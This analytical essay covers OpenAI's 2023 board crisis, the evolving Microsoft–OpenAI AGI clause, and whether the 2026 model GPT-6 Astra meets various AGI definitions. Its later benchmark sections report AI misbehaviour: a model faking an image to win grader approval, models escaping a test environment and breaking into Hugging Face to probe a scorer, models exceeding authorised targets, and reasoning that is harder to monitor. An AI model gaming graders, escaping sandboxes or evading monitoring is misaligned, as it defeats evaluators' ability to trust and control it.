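After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman, so they could still have kept him out. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his hand on AGI. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission.

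A charity may be right to close its company if the company is endangering the charity's purpose, so that answer makes sense from a charity's director, though it sounds strange from a company's. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that at the time his answer was definitely no. The practical objection is that OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work, because hundreds of researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, a conventional corporation whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

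Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also took part in the settlement talks over who would supervise OpenAI. When D'Angelo proposed a new board lineup, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him it would not work, according to Altman's texts. In court, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested that Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, though a lawyer's questions are not evidence. Altman said he had come back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people", California Insider reported.

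### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers then oversaw an outside review of the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. Its lawyers did far more than the directors had done before their vote. According to Fortune (2024), the lawyers held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and advisers and examined 30,000 documents.

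WilmerHale reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former board had led to the dismissal. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

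Taylor told reporters that the review had found "a significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. That wording does not place blame on either side, and OpenAI's is similarly careful. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means that the board was free to keep him, and the finding on discretion means that it was also free to dismiss him. Delaware law gives directors this latitude over chief executives in any case. Neither finding settles whether Altman misled the board about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or a safety review.

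Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Still, both men had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have undone that agreement. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, without the interviews or documents behind them, so outsiders could not judge the evidence for themselves.

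When Sutskever gave his deposition, his memo about Brockman was not public either. His lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. The released pages of the deposition contain no answer to one of Molo's most useful questions, why the board had decided to resign and reinstate Altman.

### Information without leverage, and leverage without information

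Better information would have helped the directors more before November 17 than after it. With advance notice of releases and a safety officer who reported to them directly, they would have known about ChatGPT before its release and could have asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. They might have fixed the problem without dismissing anyone. OpenAI later created a Safety and Security Committee, which could give directors a more direct view of safety work. But even a well-informed board would have faced employees who had shares to sell and an attractive offer from Microsoft, and most of whom wanted to keep Altman. Seeing the evidence might have changed the minds of only some of them.

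The directors might well have prevailed if they had lined up a willing successor and obtained Microsoft's agreement not to hire the staff. But this leverage would not have improved their decision, because they would still have removed a chief executive partly on unchecked secondhand claims and without hearing his side.

The same board also had the right to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision could end some of Microsoft's rights to the technology. The directors would have had to rely on technical reports from the managers they had come to distrust, and then defend their conclusion against Microsoft, an investor that had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

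## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause limited what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, and a later version also ended some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. It dates from July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. The companies changed the terms in 2023 and October 2025, and in April 2026 they removed most or all of what remained.

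### Version one: AGI outside the licence

In 2019, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would let Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), meaning its models, code and methods, but not an AGI system, even one Microsoft had helped pay for.

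The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "system" in the singular. Microsoft could have used that change to argue that a single system had to meet the definition alone, and that a collection of specialised models would not count.

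Since the definition contained no test, a lot depended on who applied it. In November 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Shortly before the board dismissed Altman, VentureBeat reported that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI also said on its website that Microsoft had accepted a request to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

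Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He was more concerned about Microsoft's position as a minority investor. A nonprofit that owns all of its company has no other shareholder to object to its choices, whereas Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with OpenAI's mission. Microsoft might have agreed that OpenAI owed it no duties, but Casey said that "just doesn’t sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate."

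Press reports in 2025 described further terms. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Microsoft could keep using existing models after an AGI declaration but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to OpenAI's best model without being free to build a replacement with that research.

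Ticong describes the board's authority to declare AGI as "sole". WIRED, relying on leaks, reported in 2025 that Microsoft had a right to contest a declaration. Both reports could be accurate, because a contract can let one party decide and the other dispute the decision. Even without an express right, Microsoft could have sued, since American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith.

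### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained another test, based on profit and known as "sufficient AGI". The agreement was undisclosed at the time, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the key passage. According to that passage, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

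The figure probably came from the caps on investors' returns. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of court filings, lists the caps on Microsoft's three main investments: $20 billion on the $1 billion from 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion from 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion from January 2023. The total of $92 billion is close to the leaked figure, and other early investors would have had caps too. If so, the test was whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its early investors everything it had promised them.

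That was a sensible protection for Microsoft. But an excellent chatbot might pass the test, and a real AGI might fail it if rivals with similar systems drove down prices.

The test was also hard to apply because "ability to generate" requires a forecast, not just confirmation of past profits. The leaked passage gives no time limit, so it is unclear whether a system that earns $5 billion a year would qualify, since it would take 20 years to reach $100 billion. The target may have changed as well. According to Ithildin, the $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The first increase would have added $12 billion and taken Microsoft's total to $104 billion. OpenAI then abolished the caps in October 2025, which left no maximum return for the test to refer to. The companies did not mention a profit test in their announcement that month, so they may have dropped it or replaced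 it with a fixed sum.

It is also unclear whether the profit test applied in addition to the board's decision or as an alternative to it. The Information's words "only when" make profit a requirement, so the directors could have sincerely concluded that AGI had arrived and still been unable to withhold it from Microsoft until the technology could make enough money. Ticong instead writes that either a declaration or sufficient profitability could have cut Microsoft off from later models. The Information's version seems likelier, because Microsoft would have had little reason to accept a second way of losing its rights.

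### The "five levels" paper

An unpublished OpenAI paper setting out five levels of general AI reportedly caused friction while the companies were renegotiating in 2025. The story comes from WIRED's reporting on leaks, and TMCnet's second-hand account places the paper at the centre of delicate negotiations over the AGI clause.

OpenAI already had a five-level scale, which the press reported in July 2024. The fourth level was AI that could help with inventions, and the fifth was AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on the scale and whether there might be a sixth level.

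A scale like this can help researchers but cause trouble in a contract dispute. For example, OpenAI might publish a paper that puts its best model at level two, and its board might declare AGI eight months later. Microsoft's lawyers would quote the paper to challenge the declaration. But if the paper described level four in terms close to the contract's definition of AGI, Microsoft would find it hard to object to a declaration once a model had reached that level. Either company could therefore have had reasons to care about how the paper was worded or whether it was published.

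The paper also raised the question of whether AGI has an arrival date. As VentureBeat noted, OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, the date of AGI is partly a matter of choice, and the 2019 contract made the power to choose it valuable.

Both chief executives publicly dismissed the concept of AGI. Nadella had called the idea of declaring AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to look for 10% growth in the world economy, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. In August 2025, Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term", The Decoder reported. Nadella had a commercial reason to play down a milestone that could end Microsoft's rights. Altman's remark is harder to explain as a bargaining tactic, because the clause gave OpenAI leverage.

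### Version two: the expert panel

On October 28, 2025, the day of its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel, what standard of proof it would use, how long it could take or whether either company could appeal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had also not named the panel's members or criteria. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it.

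Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a declaration of AGI, but nothing in the announcement let it make one. The nonprofit's board had previously held the power to declare AGI. The announcement assigned it to "OpenAI", which could have meant the board of the Foundation or that of the for-profit Group. Most directors sit on both boards but owe different duties on each.

The new agreement dropped the main promise of 2019. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not specify. Once AGI was reached, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, including the right to be the only host of the interface software developers use to access OpenAI's models, but it could still use and sell an AGI system.

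Microsoft's rights to research, however, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Lockwood rightly found the division between research and other IP unclear. Research included models meant only for internal use but excluded model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Microsoft kept its rights to those. Because a model consists largely of its weights, an internal-only model seems to belong in both categories.

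A developer would probably use its first AGI system internally before selling it. If such a system counted as research, verification would have ended Microsoft's access to it until OpenAI released it as a product.

The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above what developers then used to train leading models.

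OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year, or about $830 million for each month the panel deliberated. Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it would in effect recover about $2.7 billion, before tax, of each $10 billion that OpenAI stopped paying, but it would still be much better off if the panel did not verify AGI.

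The Foundation had the opposite interest, because its 26% stake would be worth more if the payments stopped. An outside panel was therefore a reasonable improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone. But the panel would have needed access to the model and OpenAI's test results, and the announcement included no commitment to provide either. The panel would also have been less independent if one company had chosen or paid its members.

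The panel was still part of the contract in early 2026. On February 27, when OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that the partnership's terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). According to Microsoft's copy of the statement, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. But neither the October announcement nor the one that followed in April names a panel member or reports an appointment. The companies may never have formed the panel, which would have had nothing to do until OpenAI declared AGI.

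### Version three: dates instead of AGI

The companies amended the agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but with a cap on the total (OpenAI (2026)). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, which also end Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. Neither company disclosed the size of the cap.

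OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Fortune (2026) also reported that the AGI condition on payments had been removed. The condition must no longer apply to the payments, and almost certainly no longer applies to the licence for models and products. Both now have fixed end dates, and Microsoft has already lost the exclusivity that AGI would have ended.

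It is less clear what happened to the research rights. The April terms cover IP "for models and products" and do not mention OpenAI's confidential methods. Because the April deal was an amendment, any October terms it did not change would normally remain in force. A verified declaration of AGI before the end of 2030 might therefore still end Microsoft's access to those methods, in which case the contract would still need a definition of AGI and a verification panel. The safety guardrails for models built after AGI and the computing limits on Microsoft's own work could also have survived. Alternatively, the companies may have deleted all of these terms without announcing it.

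| | Version one (2019, changed in 2023) | Version two (October 28, 2025) | Version three (April 27, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board; Microsoft could reportedly contest | OpenAI declares; an expert panel verifies | No decision needed for payments or the model licence |
| Test for AGI | The contract's version of the Charter definition; from 2023, reportedly also the ability to earn about $100 billion | A contractual definition that the announcement did not give | None announced |
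| Microsoft's rights to an AGI model | None | Through 2032, with safety guardrails, but not exclusive | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until verification or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | AGI is outside the commercial terms | Until verification | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly barred from using OpenAI's research | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's IP before a declaration | Not mentioned |

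### One declaration under each version

Suppose OpenAI declares on January 1, 2028, that a new model is AGI. At that time, OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, it pays Microsoft 20% of that revenue, and Microsoft already sells an older OpenAI model to its customers.

Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft's licence would not cover the new model. Microsoft could keep selling the older model, but its customers would have a reason to switch to the better one. The revenue share would presumably also exclude OpenAI's sales of the new model, since the commercial terms excluded AGI. If the new model accounted for half of OpenAI's revenue, the annual payment would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion.

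The 2023 profit test could delay all of this. The board would need evidence that OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit, and revenue of $50 billion would not show that without a forecast of costs. Microsoft could contest the declaration, and neither company could be sure whether Microsoft had a right to the new model until the dispute ended.

Under version two, the declaration alone would change little, though it would apparently lift the computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work. Payments would continue while the panel deliberated. If the panel verified AGI after nine months, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $7.5 billion for that period and nothing for later revenue. The agreement allowed OpenAI to spread its payments over longer, so some of the money might arrive after verification. Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and access to research methods but could sell the new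 model through 2032. If the panel rejected the declaration, payments would continue, and the research rights would still expire at the end of 2030.

Under version three, OpenAI would owe $10 billion for each year from 2028 to 2030, a total of $30 billion unless the cap reduced it. Microsoft could use the new model through 2032. The declaration could affect only the terms that the April announcement left out, such as access to research methods.

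In this example, the April 2026 amendment would cost OpenAI up to $22.5 billion more than version two. But if OpenAI never obtained a verified declaration, it might have paid for much longer under version two, because that version's announcement gave no other end date for the revenue share and no cap. OpenAI had less to gain from the amendment if it expected a panel to verify AGI soon. About two months before OpenAI agreed to it, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", according to The Daily Star. He may have doubted that a panel would agree quickly, or wanted the amendment's other terms enough to pay for them.

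### Why the companies dropped it

The companies said they wanted certainty. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "long-term clarity" and said that greater predictability would help both companies build and run their AI platforms. This is believable, since an investor in either company would have struggled to value payments that an unnamed panel might end at any time. The October agreement had already secured Microsoft's licence after AGI. The revenue share was the largest sum that still depended on verification, and the April amendment dealt with it directly.

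A share listing would have made this uncertainty more awkward for OpenAI. Public companies have to disclose their main risks, so OpenAI would have had to explain how a decision about AGI could change what it owed on all its revenue. Investors were thinking about a listing. The Daily Star, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gave a listing as a reason for the amendment, so the evidence that it was one is circumstantial.

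The difficulty of deciding whether AGI had arrived doesn't explain why the companies dropped the clause in April 2026. AGI had been hard to define since 2019, and the companies had confirmed the definition and process in February 2026, only two months earlier. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did seem to be moving away from the term in late 2025. According to The Decoder, they were aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to settle the meaning of that goal when the time came, rather than seek a version of AGI that everyone would accept.

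The timing makes more sense as part of a bargain over cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which had agreed to a cloud deal with Amazon's computing business. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, so OpenAI could sell through Amazon and others. In return, Microsoft received payments that a declaration of AGI could not end. Fortune likewise described the amendment as an exchange of flexibility for certainty.

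The companies were also used to revising their contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. The problems with deciding whether AGI had been reached probably made the clause easier to trade away, because OpenAI could not be confident of ever benefiting from it and Microsoft would give something up to remove the risk.

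### What the nonprofit lost

The nonprofit lost its most important power in October 2025, not in April 2026. Under the original terms, its board could withhold AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Microsoft had agreed to this by contract. Few mission commitments in the industry have had such a powerful counterparty. The October 2025 terms let Microsoft use AGI models through 2032 and made the judgement of whether AGI had been reached, if the board still made it, subject to a panel.

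The board's original power to declare AGI would have been difficult to use. In 2023, the board removed Altman but had to take him back within a week, after Microsoft offered his staff jobs. Declaring AGI would have threatened Microsoft's business much more directly, and employees with shares might have feared that it would lower OpenAI's value.

Even without being carried out, the threat of an AGI declaration may have helped OpenAI obtain concessions from Microsoft. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring, let it develop products with other companies and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The Foundation benefits from the concessions mainly as a shareholder, because its stake may now be worth more. It can spend the proceeds on charity, but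 that does not replace the right to withhold AGI from a commercial partner. Microsoft's licence will cover any AGI model that OpenAI releases before the end of 2032, so the Foundation would have to act before the release, through the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt it.

The amendment has one advantage for the mission, which is that billions of dollars in payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI calls a model AGI. OpenAI's directors therefore have less reason to make the declaration early, and Microsoft has less reason to fight it. But the directors also have less reason to consider the question at all. If OpenAI builds a system that meets the Charter's definition of AGI, nothing in the April 2026 announcement requires its board to say so.

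## Would a 2026 model count as AGI? A worked determination

On September 3, 2026, a little over four months after that amendment, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

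Suppose OpenAI's directors made the decision instead, or an expert panel like the one in the October 2025 agreement. No such body is known to have ruled on Astra, so the determination here is only an illustration. But the published evidence is enough to work through it and find where it gets stuck.

### Whether OpenAI has declared AGI

Press reports disagreed about who made the claim. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, attributed it to OpenAI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that the company "isn't officially calling" the model AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that the launch materials contained no formal claim.

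Horne's reading fits Brockman's words better. Brockman predicted that people would look back and date AGI to "about this time", and added that "it might be about this model." Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. In any case, an executive's opinion at a briefing is not a corporate decision, and no public report describes a vote on AGI by either of OpenAI's boards.

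OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. The September model is still the better test case because Brockman was talking about that model and OpenAI published detailed scores for it.

### The Charter's definition

The Charter requires high autonomy as well as better performance than people at most economically valuable work. Astra does well on autonomy. Once it has a goal, it can fill in forms, update records, build a website and test software largely on its own. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

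METR's time horizon is a more direct measure. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for Astra. Even a reliable reading would not settle much, because the measure requires success only half the time, and clients would not keep a contractor who failed that often.

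OpenAI built a benchmark for comparing models with human workers that comes close to the Charter's question. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average and sometimes several weeks. OpenAI developed it with professionals who had at least four years of experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. But OpenAI's score tables for Astra include no GDPval result. For the November model, OpenAI used an internal sequel, GDPval v2, and reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain does not show whether either model outperforms human workers.

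A perfect GDPval score would not be enough either, if "most" refers to wages. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of total American wages of more than $10 trillion, so the benchmark covers less than a third of paid work by value. It also leaves out most physical work.

The Remote Labor Index is a harsher test. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and count how often the agent's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects (Jones 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent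 of freelance jobs*. Astra does not appear to have a score, and to pass 50% it would have to succeed more than three times as often as Fable 5.

The best direct evidence on Astra comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models it tested, including Astra's successor, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, but it does the kind of desk work that should suit these models.

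The best score was even lower, just 12%, on *GDPx*, a benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published in November. They chose fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars, and intentionally left out government, real estate and insurance. This score deserves less weight because a model could fail nearly all of GDPx and still outperform people at most ordinary work.

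The Charter's wording allows OpenAI to argue that "outperform" includes speed and price, so a system that does passable work for a few dollars outperforms an expensive professional. But rejected work saves the client no money, and on the Remote Labor Index clients would have rejected most of what even the best agent delivered.

If the definition includes physical work, Astra does not meet it. If it covers only computer work, Astra comes much closer, but a careful panel would probably still say no. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, applied a similar definition to a rival model, Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and answered "almost".

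### The $100 billion profit test

The 2023 profit test reportedly required the ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors. It has probably lapsed, but a panel could at least start applying it by examining a set of financial accounts.

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by roughly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin was -109%, or an operating loss of $10.9 billion. If the test is about actual earnings, OpenAI fails it.

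The leaked wording is about ability, however. OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion in the quarter, so its revenue would have to more than double, with no rise in costs, for it to break even. OpenAI could reply that much of this money presumably went on developing future models, and that a test of existing systems should count only the cost of running them. It could add that it cut prices to win customers and that only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Anthropic lost only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, which suggests that OpenAI's losses come more from its spending and prices than from any limit on what such models can earn.

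Even if the panel accepts all this, Astra alone had little time to earn such a sum, because OpenAI released its successor within eleven weeks. If "systems" means the whole line of models, the panel is forecasting OpenAI's financial performance. Without a deadline and a rule on which costs count, the panel could defend either answer.

### Two definitions from researchers

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) grades general AI systems by comparing them with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. The three higher grades require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th, and above all humans. The grades depend on what a system can do, whether or not it has been deployed, so a model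 could qualify without replacing any workers.

Astra is at least Emerging. It may well be Competent, but nobody has compared it with median skilled adults across such a range of tasks, and the paper did not supply a finished test. In mathematics, Astra is far above the median. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But a grade for general ability also depends on ordinary tasks. Astra is uneven even when compared with other AI models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it first on Epoch's combined index of capabilities but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

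*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead uses a theory of human intelligence from psychology. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI on ten abilities worth ten points each, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Astra does not appear to have an official score.

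GPT-5 got no points for storing new long-term memories. A model with the same gap and full marks for everything else would score 90%. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, partly makes up for this gap in Astra by letting the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a missing ability rather than supply it. An employer might not care about the difference, since a model that keeps good notes can do the job, but the score would depend on whether the workaround counts as memory.

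| Test | What it requires | Latest figure | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, all paid work | Better than people at most work, including physical work | No economy-wide score; best agent 16.1% on freelance projects (The Decoder) | No |
| Charter, computer work only | Better than people at most desk work | Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Probably not |
| Profit test | Ability to earn about $100 billion | $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 (Jin) | Not on earnings; ability depends on a forecast |
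| *Levels of AGI* | "Competent": median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | No official grade for Astra | "Emerging", yes; "Competent", unproven |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult's range of abilities, scored as 100% | GPT-5 scored 57%; no official score for Astra | Unproven |

### How the set-up changes the score

The most disputed number about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that does not define AGI. It puts an AI agent in a game-like environment it has never seen, with no instructions, and the agent must work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on launch day Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with another.

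ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its standard harness to compare different companies' models fairly. According to Business Standard, this harness removes the model's internal reasoning after every move, while the adapter for OpenAI's models lets Astra keep it. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still did not treat the result as proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

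If a contract set the threshold at 90% without naming a harness, each company could produce a valid score in its own favour. The standard harness is the right one for ranking models. The adapter seems better for deciding whether a system is AGI, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The Charter refers to systems, and a system includes the software around the model. But a panel would have to check that nobody had tuned that software to the test. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real-world use and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but the panel would need access to the harness to confirm this.

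The harness also affects comparisons over time. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web (2026) repeats the comparison. The table's footnote mentions the changed harness only for Astra. If Sol ran on the standard harness, the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain, and the rest of the jump to 99.9% came from the changed harness.

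Small scoring choices also change results on work benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine tasks are about 7% of the test, enough to move an average by several points. The choice of grader matters even more, and when the Remote Labor Index team tried AI judges instead of people, GPT-5.5's score was almost three times too high. Checking a design often means opening it in professional software, which AI judges do badly.

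### Contamination, flawed questions and cheating

A model's training data may have included the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new questions may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a panel that saw only the perfect score would have greatly overestimated how well Astra handles new problems.

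The questions can also be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced Tier 4, its hardest mathematics test, with a corrected version. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. A contract that named the original test would have tied billions of dollars to faulty answers, and one that named "FrontierMath" without a version would have left the parties arguing over which to use.

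Some models get marks without doing the work. On an architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI reports that Astra stayed within its authorised target in every run of a later evaluation based on that incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards went beyond it 48% of the time. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

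A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would in real work. It might take more care than usual, which would inflate its results, or underperform, which could keep it below a threshold. Evaluators look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring. That would make it harder for a panel to detect Astra behaving differently under test, though it does not show that Astra does so.

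### What five experts add

An expert panel is supposed to reduce mistakes, and there is some mathematics behind the idea. Suppose a panel has five judges, each of whom gives the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

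The total is about 84%, a gain of 14 points over a single judge. With 25 independent judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

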